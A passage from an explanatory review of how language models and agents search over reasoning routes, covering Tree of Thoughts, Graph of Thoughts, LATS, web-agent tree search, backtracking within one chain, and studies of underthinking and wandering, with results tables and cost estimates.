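| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 74.7% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 83.2% |

Beam search took traps more often than the single-step agent but was slightly more accurate, presumably because it also kept other routes open. All the methods compared did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap, so the first move accounted for most of the difference between methods.

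The trap rates probably come only from questions where a trap existed, because an agent that took a trap on more than half of all questions and recovered from one error in twenty could not have answered 71.5% correctly. So the table shows how the methods deal with traps but doesn't show how common traps are.

The models, versions of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, date from 2024. A result from ALFWorld, the household game, suggests that training can remove much of the problem. Some plausible actions in the game lead to dead ends that the agent can't get out of. ReAct completed 61.3% of the tasks, ReAct with beam search 66.7% and ReAct with FLARE 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4% without search, which is about one task in 200 fewer than ReAct with FLARE. Wang and colleagues classify the trained model's lookahead as partial, because the training builds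 some knowledge of later consequences into the weights.

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models recover from a bad start. They cut chains on competition mathematics at the first "Alternatively" and had the model answer from the opening part alone. When that early answer was wrong, the full chain's answer was about 40 percentage points less likely to be right. Difficult questions could cause both errors, but the gap was still 33 points on the easier ones.

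In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues tested the effect of the opening directly by starting the model's reasoning with a correct solution in which they had changed only the final number, by 1 or 10. Compared with an unchanged solution, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for a small DeepSeek model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. About a third of the altered chains still recovered. Sharon describes chain of thought in classical search terms, as a single path on which early errors "inevitably" lead to a wrong or inferior result, which is too strong for reasoning models given these recoveries.

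The changed number was a slip, not a choice of route. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) tested commitment to a route with grid puzzles, such as connecting numbered islands with bridges. They inserted the beginning of a wrong route into partly finished correct solutions and let a model continue. Accuracy fell by about 11 points, much less than the total failure in the proofs. Prompts that encouraged planning and backtracking made no meaningful difference.

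In *ParaThinker* (2025), a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters continued from flawed openings of up to 1,600 tokens, and it reached the right answer less often as the openings got longer. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes later reasoning that sometimes justifies an early mistake instead of revising it.

### A task in which only the first step is hard

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, isolated the choice of route in a path-finding task. Several separate paths lead outward from a central node. The model gets a shuffled list of all the links and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write the nodes from the center to the goal. To choose the first node after the center, the model has to identify which path ends at the goal. Each later node is easy to find because only one link leads outward from the node before it.

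The researchers trained several models, including GPT-2 Large, on 200,000 examples until they reproduced the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with d paths, accuracy was only about 1/d (50% for two paths, 20% for five), the same as guessing. Except on graphs with many paths, models that were started on a random path followed it to its end almost every time, so most of their errors came from choosing the wrong path.

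Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this failure from the accumulation of errors. The formula pⁿ describes a model that usually knows the right next step, so a program that checks for errors and backtracks could correct its plan. In this failure, the model never learned to choose the first step. During training, it always saw the correct earlier nodes, so it quickly learned to find each next node in the list of links. It could then learn to plan only from predicting the first node, which provides too little information about how to find the path.

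Training the models to write the path in reverse made the task much easier, because only one link leads back from each node. The reversed path is also a single chain, so a model could write it as a chain of thought and then copy the nodes in the required order. The experiment therefore shows that a model can fail when it has to commit to a route before working out the consequences, but not that a linear chain can't plan.

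If the model only guesses the first node, a program could generate many paths and keep one that reaches the goal. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found that training can make this less effective. They trained two small models on a similar task with two branches. Accuracy on a single attempt rose steadily, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right first rose and then fell. The models became highly confident in their chosen branch, whether it was right or wrong. In the two-route example, this would be like B's probability falling from 0.1 to almost zero, so that even ten chains would rarely include it. The same loss occurred with reinforcement learning.

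Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect on GSM8K when a model had to choose between solving a problem in words and in code. The effect was much weaker when the training data contained both types of solution for every problem than when half the problems had one type and the rest had the other.

Later work has continued to use the path-finding task to test training methods. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes it as a textbook counterexample to learning by next-token prediction. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that ordinary language models can represent a solution, but considers it an open question whether the usual training can find one. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) trained models to predict two tokens ahead and found that they learned to work backwards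 from the goal. All these experiments train models specifically for the task, so they provide little evidence of how often a large reasoning model meets a first step it can't work out.

### Tasks at risk

Committing to one route is most dangerous when an early choice decides the outcome, feedback comes late and the local cues are misleading. An early choice is decisive if the model can't undo it, as with some actions in ALFWorld. In a mathematics problem, the model can start again if it detects that its current route won't work, though this uses more tokens. In the Game of 24, many chains have already failed after their first equation.

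Feedback can correct a poor choice if it comes early. The ReAct agent that looked up "High Plains" found at once that the name had two meanings and needed only one more search. An agent that has misdiagnosed a fault may get no such feedback. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that keep refining a plan based on a wrong diagnosis, so that their later steps are consistent with each other but still wrong. Delay also mattered in the knowledge-graph tests, where the single-step agent's accuracy fell faster than the lookahead agent's as questions required more links.

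Even when the first choice is decisive and feedback comes late, committing to one route does little harm if the most plausible first step is usually right, as it is in many school problems. It becomes dangerous when the most plausible step is wrong, for example when a link in a knowledge graph matches the words of the question but leads away from the answer. The same cue can also mislead an evaluator, so trying a second route helps only if the evaluator has better information than the model had when it chose the first.

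## Branching search and its results against a single chain

In a single chain, the model continues from whatever step it wrote last. In Tree of Thoughts, the best-known form of branching search, a program has the model propose several candidates for the next step and rate them, then continues only from the best. When Yao, Yu and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 in 2023, it solved 18 times as many puzzles as a single chain on one task and scored one percentage point higher on another.

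### The four parts of Tree of Thoughts

Each state in the search is the question plus the thoughts written so far, s = [x, z₁ … zᵢ], which is the same text a chain would have at that point. Setting up such a search requires four decisions.

One choice in branching search is how to split the task into thoughts. Yao, Yu and colleagues made each thought an equation in the Game of 24, a word in crosswords, and a whole plan in a writing task.

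Another choice is how to propose candidates. For long thoughts, such as plans, the program sends the same prompt several times, and random sampling makes the replies differ. For short thoughts, separate samples would often be identical, so the program asks for a list of options in one reply. Sharon warns that a list may be less varied than separate samples, because models trained to be helpful assistants tend to fall back on a few likely ideas.

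The third decision is how to score states. The model can rate each state separately, or it can compare several and vote for the most promising. Voting suits tasks like writing, where a half-finished text is hard to judge on its own.

The last is the search order. Breadth-first search advances all its routes together. If Sₜ₋₁ is the set of states kept so far, the program forms

S′ₜ = { [s, z] : s in Sₜ₋₁, z one of the candidates proposed for s }

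and keeps the b states in S′ₜ with the highest scores. This is beam search with a language model as the scorer, so it can drop a good route early in the way described above. Depth-first search follows the most promising route until it either finishes or reaches a state whose score is at or below a threshold. It then backtracks to the parent state and tries the next candidate. Sharon's review of later work finds that researchers tend to use best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring state anywhere in the tree, for short, predictable tasks. For long ones they prefer depth-first search and other methods that look further ahead.

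### The search on 4, 9, 10 and 13

In the Game of 24, the model rates each state three times. Each rating is "sure", "likely" or "impossible", depending on whether the model judges that the remaining numbers can still make 24. According to Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), the program then adds 20 points for each "sure", 1 for each "likely" and 0.001 for each "impossible", so scores range from 0.003 to 60.

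The table shows a small search that keeps two states per round (b = 2), assuming that the model proposes only these equations and rates them all correctly.

| Round | Numbers available | Equation | Numbers left | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | 60 | Kept |
| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | 60 | Kept |
| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | 0.003 | Pruned |
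| 2 | 4, 4, 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | 60 | Kept |
| 2 | 4, 4, 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | 0.003 | Pruned |
| 2 | 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | 60 | Kept |
| 2 | 6, 9, 13 | 6 + 9 = 15 | 13, 15 | 0.003 | Pruned |
| 3 | 4, 6 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | 60 | Kept |

In a final step, the model combines the equations into (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. A single chain that began with 4 + 9 would fail, because this leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot be combined to make 24. In the branching search, the program drops that equation before any later step uses it.

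The two surviving branches are the same solution in a different order. Both arrive at 4 and 6, so the search spends computation on the same solution twice. Classical search programs avoid this by detecting duplicates, and Sharon points out that a tree of thoughts could do the same if the program can tell that two texts describe the same situation.

GPT-4's ratings of the same state can conflict. Hugging Face published the log of a GPT-4 search on 1, 1, 1 and 8. One of the seven first candidates left 1, 2 and 8, which make 24 as (1 + 2) × 8, but GPT-4 rated that state "sure" once, "likely" once and "impossible" once. Its score of 21.001 was still high enough for the program to keep it. The settings required the program to keep five states, so it also kept three that GPT-4 had rated "impossible" all three times. Two of those three left the same numbers.

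### Large gains on puzzles

Yao, Yu and colleagues ran their main test on 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles, chosen by how long people take to solve them.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain | 4.0% |
| Most common answer of 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree, keeping 1 state per round | 45% |
| Tree, keeping 5 states per round | 74% |

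About 60% of the chains had failed by the end of the first equation, which is three words long. Roughly nine in ten of the remaining chains failed later.

"Best of 100" counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 chains is correct. This is a fair measure for this game because a short program can check an equation. If every chain had a 4% chance on every puzzle, 100 chains would solve about 98% of the puzzles (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰), but they solved only 49%. The successes must have been concentrated on some puzzles, while GPT-4 failed all 100 attempts on about half of them.

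The tree with b = 1 keeps one continuation at each step, as a chain does, and never returns to an earlier state, yet it solved 45% of the problems. Most of the improvement over a single chain therefore came from comparing several equations before choosing one. Keeping five continuations at each step added the other 29 percentage points.

The crosswords had a five-by-five grid, and each thought was a word for one clue. The model searched depth-first, filling in the most promising word, judging whether the remaining clues still had possible answers, and backtracking when one seemed to have none. A single chain got 15.6% of the words right and the tree got 60%. Without backtracking, the tree got only 20%, so nearly all of the gain depended on it. Backtracking probably mattered more here than in the number puzzle because three remaining numbers are few enough to test at once, while a wrong word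 in a crossword often looks fine until the crossing words don't fit.

The third task was to write four paragraphs, each ending with one of four given, unrelated sentences. In the tree search, GPT-4 wrote five plans, voted for one, wrote five passages from it and voted again. In a blind comparison, some of the researchers preferred the tree's passage in 41 cases and the chain's in 21, and found the two about equally coherent in 38. GPT-4's own ratings out of 10 averaged 7.56 for the tree and 6.93 for the chain.

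These results are history rather than a guide to current reasoning models.

### Small gains on school mathematics and general questions

Yao, Yu and colleagues also tested tree search on two ordinary question sets. Accuracy rose from 86% with a single chain to 90% on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, which contains yes-or-no questions that combine several facts.

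The GSM8K and StrategyQA results deserve as much attention as the puzzle results because their questions are closer to those people actually ask. The researchers picked the puzzles and the writing task because GPT-4 did badly on them with ordinary prompts, so large gains there don't show how often branching helps in general. With samples of 100 questions, the size used for the Game of 24, even a four-point difference could easily be chance.

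Branching also had less to correct on GSM8K, because a single chain already solved 86% of the problems. Branching gained about 4 of the remaining 14 percentage points. Some of the remaining errors were probably misreadings of the problem, which the same model can repeat on every branch.

StrategyQA has a different obstacle. If the model lacks a fact, none of its branches will contain that fact, and the model is no better able to detect the error when it rates the branches. Tree search gained one point but took several times as much computation. On both sets, a user would have had to run the search on every question, because the method doesn't identify in advance the few that need it.

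### What the tree cost

Yao, Yu and colleagues report that tree search cost an average of $0.74 per Game of 24 puzzle and generated 5,500 tokens, while 100 chains cost $0.47 and generated 6,700 tokens. In 2023 Microsoft charged 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens and 6 cents per 1,000 output tokens for GPT-4, the same rates listed on OpenAI's *GPT-4* page.

At those rates, the output of the 100 chains cost 40 cents. The other 7 cents would have paid for about 2,200 input tokens. Dividing $0.47 by 100 gives about half a cent per chain, but a chain generated by itself would cost more, because the 100 chains shared the cost of the prompt.

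A single chain has about 67 output tokens, which cost 0.4 cents, and it also needs a full prompt. If all 100 chains came from one call, the prompt had 2,200 tokens and a single chain costs 7 cents, so the tree cost 11 times as much. The prompt was probably shorter, because it contained five worked examples, each about as long as a chain, and about 450 tokens should have been enough. The program would then have sent the prompt about five times, for 20 chains each time. A single chain would cost about 1.8 cents, and the tree would have cost about 40 times as much.

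The token counts listed for the tree search don't account for its stated price of 74 cents. The 5,500 output tokens cost 33 cents and the 1,400 input tokens cost another 4, for a total of 37 cents, half the stated price. The input count is probably too low. The prompt for rating a state contains eight worked examples and is about 400 tokens long, so 1,400 tokens would cover only three or four ratings, and even the small search above needs eight ratings. An input count of about 14,000 tokens would account for the full price.

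The tree solved about 50% more puzzles than the 100 chains. If the stated prices are right, the tree cost $1.00 per solved puzzle, compared with $0.96 for the chains.

### Graphs that merge their branches

A tree can compare branches but can't combine them. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) added an operation that merges several thoughts into one. The branches spread out as in a tree, then merge through a mirror image of that tree into a single thought.

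The earlier comparison of shapes by latency and volume comes from this paper. The table gives both values for an example with 25 thoughts after the question and k = 4.

| Shape | Latency (steps to the final thought) | Volume (earlier thoughts that can feed into it) |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | 25 | 25 |
| k separate chains | 6 or 7 | 6 or 7 |
| Tree with k branches per thought | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
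| Tree that merges again | 4 | 25 |

The merging graph spreads to 4 thoughts and then 16, and narrows to 4 and finally 1.

To test whether merging improves the answers, Besta and colleagues had GPT-3.5 sort lists of digits, a task in which it often lost or repeated digits when the lists were long. Their program split the list into parts, had the model sort each part several times, kept the best version of each and had the model merge them in pairs. The evaluator, an ordinary program, added the number of neighboring pairs in the wrong order to the differences between how often each digit occurred in the input and in the output. For example, sorting 3, 1, 3, 0 as 0, 1, 3 would score 1, because the order is right but one 3 is missing.

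On lists of 128 digits, the graph had a median error about 62% lower than a tree's and cost at least 31% less. Its advantage grew with the length of the list. Compared with a narrower, deeper and cheaper tree, it was hardly better at 32 digits, but its median error was 61% lower at 64 and 69% lower at 128. It also made about 65% fewer errors than a single chain at 64 digits, but cost much more.

The gain seems to come mostly from splitting the task, since short lists are easier to sort. A chain could also sort the parts one after another and then merge them, but it would take longer. A person has to design the graph in advance, which is simple for sorting but much harder for a problem whose parts aren't known at the start.

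### Searching over an agent's actions

For an agent, each branch can include an action and its result. LATS, the tree-search agent whose running time and energy use came up earlier, builds such a tree from ReAct steps. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted it from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programs for the game of Go made famous. It repeats six operations:

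1. Selection: starting from the root, the program moves down the tree to the most promising state it has not yet extended.
2. Expansion: the model proposes several next actions, usually five, and the environment returns an observation for each.
3. Evaluation: the program scores each new state. The score combines the model's own rating with how often the model proposed the same action.
4. Simulation: the agent continues from the best new state until the attempt ends.
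5. Backpropagation: the program averages the outcome into the value of every state along the route.
6. Reflection: after a failure, the model writes down what went wrong, and later attempts have this note in their context.

Selection has to balance states that look good against states that the search has barely tried. For a state s with parent p, the program computes

UCT(s) = V(s) + w · √(ln N(p) / N(s))

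V is the average value so far, N counts visits, and w sets the weight of exploration. Suppose the search has visited a parent 10 times, one child with a value of 0.7 eight times, and another with a value of 0.5 twice. With w = 1, the totals are 1.24 and 1.57, so the search tries the second child next, despite its lower value. A single chain has no equivalent because it produces no results for the actions it rejects.

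Zhou and colleagues tested the method mainly with GPT-3.5. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems.

| Task | ReAct | Best of many ReAct runs | Reflexion | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 32% | 38% | 51% | 63% |
| WebShop | 28% | 32% | 35% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 56.9% | Not tested | 68.1% | 83.8% |

In the HotpotQA tests, as in Simhadri's Reflexion tests, the program checked each submitted answer against the true one. LATS could make up to 50 attempts, so its 63% score is the share of questions it got right at least once. The other methods' answers were checked the same way, but even 250 separate ReAct runs reached only 42%. Extending promising attempts therefore worked much better than starting again each time. LATS used an average of 173,000 tokens on each question it got right.

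On WebShop, LATS bought a fully suitable product in five more of the 50 tasks than ReAct did, a difference that could be due to chance. The HumanEval result is the most convincing, because the search relied on tests the model had written itself, and the researchers used the real tests only to grade the final program. The benefit was smaller with a stronger model, though. GPT-4 solved 80.1% of the problems directly, 91.0% with Reflexion and 92.7% with LATS, which solved about three more problems than Reflexion.

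Most of LATS's gain on HotpotQA depended on the model's ratings. Without them, its score fell from 63% to 37%, not far above plain ReAct. Removing the written reflections instead lowered the score by only five points.

### Tree search on websites

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, applied a simpler search to realistic copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. Their program samples 20 suggestions for the next action, tries the five most common, and adds the resulting pages to a queue, always continuing from the page with the highest priority. Each page's score is the average of 20 ratings by a multimodal model, which looks at screenshots and gives 1 if the task is complete, 0.5 if the agent is on the right track, and 0 otherwise. After examining at most 20 pages, the program goes to the best one it found.

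On VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks that require looking at images, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%. It more than doubled the rate of Llama 3 70B, a weaker model, from 7.6% to 16.7%. On the 812 tasks of WebArena, search raised GPT-4o's rate from 15.0% to 19.2%. The agent could take at most five actions in these tests. Allowing GPT-4o 30 actions without search raised its VisualWebArena rate only to 19.8%, so the extra actions helped less than search did.

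Koh and colleagues varied the method on 200 of the tasks, on which GPT-4o without search succeeded 24.5% of the time:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Examine up to 5 pages per search | 32.0% |
| Examine up to 20 pages per search | 37.0% |
| Same, with one rating per page instead of 20 | 28.5% |
| Same, with the true result as the score | 43.5% |
| Finish about 7 separate runs and pick the best | 30% |

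Picking among finished runs leveled off at about 30%. Search did better from the smallest budget on, with roughly the same computation as five separate runs. Score quality mattered about as much as the amount of search, since rating each page only once lost most of the benefit of search.

Branching search is slower than a single chain because a search of 20 pages can take up to 20 times as many model calls as one step of an ordinary agent, and the agent may search again before its next step.

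### Actions that can't be undone

A program can backtrack easily when a state consists only of text, because it can send the earlier text again. LATS relies on being able to return to earlier states, which Zhou and colleagues name as one of its two main limitations, along with the computation it requires.

On a website, the state also includes the page, the scroll position, half-completed forms and whatever the server has stored. The browser's back button may lose some of this, so Koh and colleagues reset the whole environment whenever the search backtracked and repeated every action that led to the chosen page. That works on a copy of a shop, but on a real one, an agent that tries "place order" during the search makes a real purchase.

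In *WebOperator*, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) built a search that distinguishes temporary changes, such as scrolling or opening a menu, from persistent ones, such as submitting a form or deleting an item. The agent explores with safe actions first and postpones destructive ones. Before a click, the program predicts from the element's type and label whether the action is destructive. It treats links and buttons marked "search" as usually safe, and most other buttons as potentially destructive. After the click, it checks whether the browser only fetched data from the server, which is normally harmless, or posted or deleted data, which is not.

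To backtrack, the program opens a second browser tab, jumps to the nearest page it can reach by URL, and repeats only the actions after that. At each step it compares the page with a stored copy. If they differ, it abandons the attempt and leaves the original tab unchanged.

After the agent takes a destructive action, the program discards all earlier states and starts a new tree from the current page. Like a single chain, the search then cannot return to any state before that action. The program checks for destructive actions only after the click, so the check cannot prevent a mistake. It only stops the program from relying on pages that may no longer be valid.

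With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 19.2% for Koh and colleagues' search. But Dihan and colleagues also improved how the agent proposes actions, filters out invalid ones and merges duplicates, so the gain can't be attributed to safer backtracking alone. AgentOccam had already reached 43.1% without tree search.

An agent can avoid real side effects by simulating its actions. Koh and colleagues suggest training a model to predict what each action would do, so the agent could search the predicted outcomes and carry out only the actions it chooses. The quality of the search would then depend on the accuracy of the predictions. Koh and colleagues consider programming and spreadsheets easier settings, because an agent can restore an earlier version of a file when a branch fails.

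## Backtracking written inside one chain

Tree search relies on an outside program, but a model can also search in its own text, by trying a route, rejecting it and returning to an earlier point within one reply. The line of text then records a walk through a tree, as in this short example for the puzzle 4, 9, 10 and 13:

| Step | Text the model writes | Move in the search |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 13 − 9 = 4. Left: 4, 4, 10. | Try a first equation |
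| z₂ | 4 + 4 = 8. Left: 8, 10. | Go one level deeper |
| z₃ | 8 and 10 give 18, 2, 80, 0.8 or 1.25. No 24. | Reject the route |
| z₄ | Back to 4, 4, 10. | Return to an earlier state |
| z₅ | 10 − 4 = 6. Left: 4, 6. | Try another branch |
| z₆ | 4 × 6 = 24. | Reach the goal |

The model backtracks in z₄. It can't delete the dead end, so it copies the earlier state to the end of the text and continues from there. It samples the next step from p(z₅ | x, z₁ … z₄), which conditions on the failed branch, whereas a tree-search program would leave that branch out and sample from p(z₅ | x, z₁). Keeping the dead end in the text can help the model avoid trying 4 + 4 again. But the model has to copy the right state. If it wrote "back to 4, 10, 13", the rest of the search would be about a different puzzle.

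### From search examples to trained search

In *Algorithm of Thoughts*, Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues (2024) got GPT-4 to write searches with backtracking by putting five examples in the prompt. Unlike ordinary chain-of-thought examples, these recorded the researchers' own searches, including wrong turns, in a uniform format.

The difference shows in a problem that asks for 24 from the numbers 11, 10, 5 and 1. After ordinary examples, the model wrote 11 − 10 = 1, 1 × 1 = 1 and 5 × 1 = 5, then gave an expression worth 4 and wrote that it equaled 24. After search examples, it tried several first equations, reached 11 + 1 = 12, dropped two continuations and found the solution (11 + 1) × 10 / 5.

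The test used the same 100 puzzles as Tree of Thoughts. The last column applies GPT-4's 2023 prices to the token counts.

| Method | Solved | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 4% | 1 | 421 | 46 | 1.5 cents |
| Tree, keeping 5 states | 69% | 109 | 13,900 | 5,500 | 75 cents |
| Search in one reply | 71% | 1 | 5,450 | 998 | 22 cents |

The tree's input count here is about ten times the one its inventors listed, and it accounts for the 74 cents per puzzle they reported. With 100 puzzles, 71% and 69% are effectively the same, so the written search matched the tree for less than a third of the price. It still cost about 14 times as much as a plain chain. In 9% of the puzzles, GPT-4 reached its length limit before finding a solution, and in another 7% it found one but then wrote it out wrongly or kept searching. On GSM8K, a version of the method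 without examples scored 89%, compared with 90% for the tree and 86% for a single chain.

For weaker models, training on search records has a larger effect than prompting. GPT-3.5 solved 3% of the puzzles with either kind of prompt. After further training on 900 examples, it solved 12% when the examples were ordinary chains and 63% when they were search records.

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a model on such records from the start. Their task was Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target can be any number, here from 10 to 100. Simple search programs attempted 500,000 puzzles, and the researchers wrote out each search as text, including dead ends and backtracking. Only 57% of these records reached a solution. A small model trained on them solved 51.3% of new puzzles, while the same model trained on 500,000 clean solutions solved 25.7%.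 The comparison slightly favors the model trained on searches, because it could try many routes while the other wrote one short answer.

The researchers then had the search model attempt more puzzles, and either trained it further on its successful searches or rewarded it for correct, short ones. Each method raised its score by 5 or 6 points. The improved models also solved about 36% of a sample of puzzles on which the original programs had failed, and about 4% of those that none of the programs' strategies could solve.

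Today's reasoning models went through reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. If attempts that abandon a bad route succeed more often, this training makes abandoning bad routes more common, even though it doesn't prescribe a search method. *From System 1 to System 2*, a 2025 survey of reasoning models, reports that they pursue alternative routes in replies that often exceed 2,000 tokens, and that they sometimes work through easy problems several times. *ReJump* (2025) compares how models search by redrawing each chain as a tree with jumps between its nodes. In tests that included the Game of 24, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini reached similar accuracy, but Grok explored fewer paths and made shorter jumps.

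### Recent scores on the Game of 24

Reasoning models score far higher in one reply than the 4% that GPT-4 managed with a single chain in 2023. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) tested three reasoning models on an easier and a harder set of puzzles:

| Model | Easier set | Harder set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 65% | 76% |
| o3 | 85% | 22% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 32% | 47% |

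The paper concludes that trial-and-error search remains difficult for such models, and o3's 63-point drop supports this. But all three models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have followed.

*MIRAGE* (2026) reports a higher score, 99.2%, for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, using a method that selects perspectives for the model to reason from. The method needed an average of only 1.13 perspectives per puzzle. The result comes from a single run on a different set of puzzles, and the difference in puzzles probably explains much of the model's 23-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

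Newer models can still do poorly without training in this kind of search. In *MDToC* (2025), GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, solved 9% of the puzzles with a chain-of-thought prompt and 88% with a tree.

### What the dead ends cost

Claude Fable 5.1 generates 69 tokens per second, so a 4,000-token search in one chain takes 58 seconds, including the time spent on parts the model later rejects. Ten separate 400-token answers total the same number of tokens but can be generated in parallel in about 6 seconds.

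The long chain also needs more computation. To write a token, the model compares it with every earlier token in the text, so this part of the work grows with the square of the length. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, give the number of operations for one chain of T tokens as

L · (c · T + d · T(T + 1)/2)

L is the number of layers, d is the model's width, and c is the fixed work per token in each layer. For the small model used on Countdown, one 4,000-token chain takes about 40% more operations than ten 400-token answers combined.

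A search record can also be too long for the model's context. The model that Gandhi and colleagues trained could read 4,096 tokens, which suited Countdown puzzles with four numbers, but a search record for five numbers can reach 60,000 tokens. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) points out that Gandhi and colleagues kept their records short by using search programs that skip unpromising branches, and that this made the programs miss some solutions.

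### One long search or many short answers

Qin and colleagues tested whether the benefits of backtracking outweigh these drawbacks. For both Countdown and Sudoku, they trained two kinds of small model from scratch. The backtracking model learned from complete search records, while the direct model learned only from the correct path in each record. They then compared the two at equal computation on 200 new puzzles. The backtracking model wrote one search of up to 4,096 tokens, while the direct model wrote many independent solutions and was counted as solving a puzzle if any of them was correct.

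At every compute budget, the direct model did better on Countdown and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to search depth. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three equations, so starting over loses little work. A hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells, and starting over after a mistake in the fortieth discards 39 correct entries.

To check this, they made Countdown deeper by joining two puzzles, so the model had to reach one target before starting on the next. The direct model's lead shrank, and in some cases the backtracking model did better. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, the backtracking model's lead shrank too, at least for the larger of two model sizes.

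Part of the backtracking model's trouble on Countdown came from its training records. It imitated the search program, including its inefficiencies, and making the model larger didn't help. It also wrote out every small step. When the researchers left the last step of each route out of the records, the number of puzzles solved rose from 102 to 124 out of 200, about as many as the direct model solved.

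Reinforcement learning helped even more. The backtracking model then solved nearly 70% of the puzzles, compared with 57% for the search program it originally learned from. The direct model also improved, to about 42% on a single attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones added little.

The models had at most 144 million parameters, so the size of these effects may not carry over to large reasoning models. The direct model's win also depended on a perfect checker. When the researchers used its most common answer instead, many attempts did about as well as one.

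### Leaving a good route too soon

A model that can switch approaches can also abandon one that would have worked. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, another early reasoning model, on hard mathematics and science questions, and used a separate model to split each reply wherever the approach actually changed. On a set of competition problems, wrong replies were on average 225% longer than right ones and switched approach 418% more often.

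This alone doesn't show that switching does harm, because a model stuck on a hard problem will try more approaches. Wang and colleagues therefore had two other models judge whether each abandoned approach could have led to the known answer. More than 70% of the wrong replies contained at least one that could have. In one of these replies, QwQ had a workable approach after 411 tokens, then tried 24 more and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens.

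Judging errors make the 70% less impressive. In a check, the judges wrongly approved about 18% of bad approaches. If those errors were independent, a reply with ten bad approaches would have an 87% chance of containing at least one that the judges approved.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that made switching approaches harder. For the first 600 tokens of each approach, the researchers subtracted 3 from the logits of words such as "alternatively", which cut their odds to about a twentieth.

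| Model and questions | Normal | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ, competition mathematics (2024) | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| QwQ, hardest school-competition problems | 83.1% | 83.7% |
| QwQ, graduate-level science | 57.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, competition mathematics (2024) | 73.8% | 74.8% |

QwQ gained almost 6 points on one set, which had only 30 problems, and little on the others. For DeepSeek-R1, the penalty cut switching words from 13.8 to 5.7 per reply but raised accuracy by just one point, so most of its switches were probably harmless. Prompting it to finish every idea lowered accuracy slightly.

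*SmartSwitch* (2025) addresses the same problem and attributes it to switching too early rather than to switching itself, since a model has to be able to leave a route that doesn't work. It also finds that premature switches are more common on harder problems and in wrong answers. A penalty on switching keeps a model from leaving good routes, but it also makes the model more likely to stay on bad ones.

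### Wandering through the possibilities

In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argue that reasoning models wander rather than search systematically. They call a search systematic if every move is legal, it reaches a solution, and it contains no unnecessary steps.

Their formula shows why this might go unnoticed on easy problems. Suppose a problem is a tree of d two-way choices with m solutions among its endpoints, and the model remembers to explore any given branch with probability q. Its chance of finding a solution is

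1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.9 and ten solutions, the model succeeds 98.6% of the time at a depth of 11 but only 35% of the time at a depth of 31, so a test with shallow problems would make it look almost perfect. The formula assumes that the model misses each solution independently, although a model that misses a branch would miss every solution on it.

Lu and colleagues found many examples of wandering in the Game of 24. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, which make 24 as 8 × (2 + 13 − 12), one model kept retrying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 after finding that it equals 19. Another alternated between two failed expressions about 90 times, until it ran out of tokens. In other tasks, models returned to the wrong earlier state. Lu and colleagues suggest that this happens because a chain of thought has no separate record of which states the model has visited and where it should return.

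In one test, six models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of them repeated. All six found a smaller share of the orderings as the total number grew, and the share fell sooner for smaller models.

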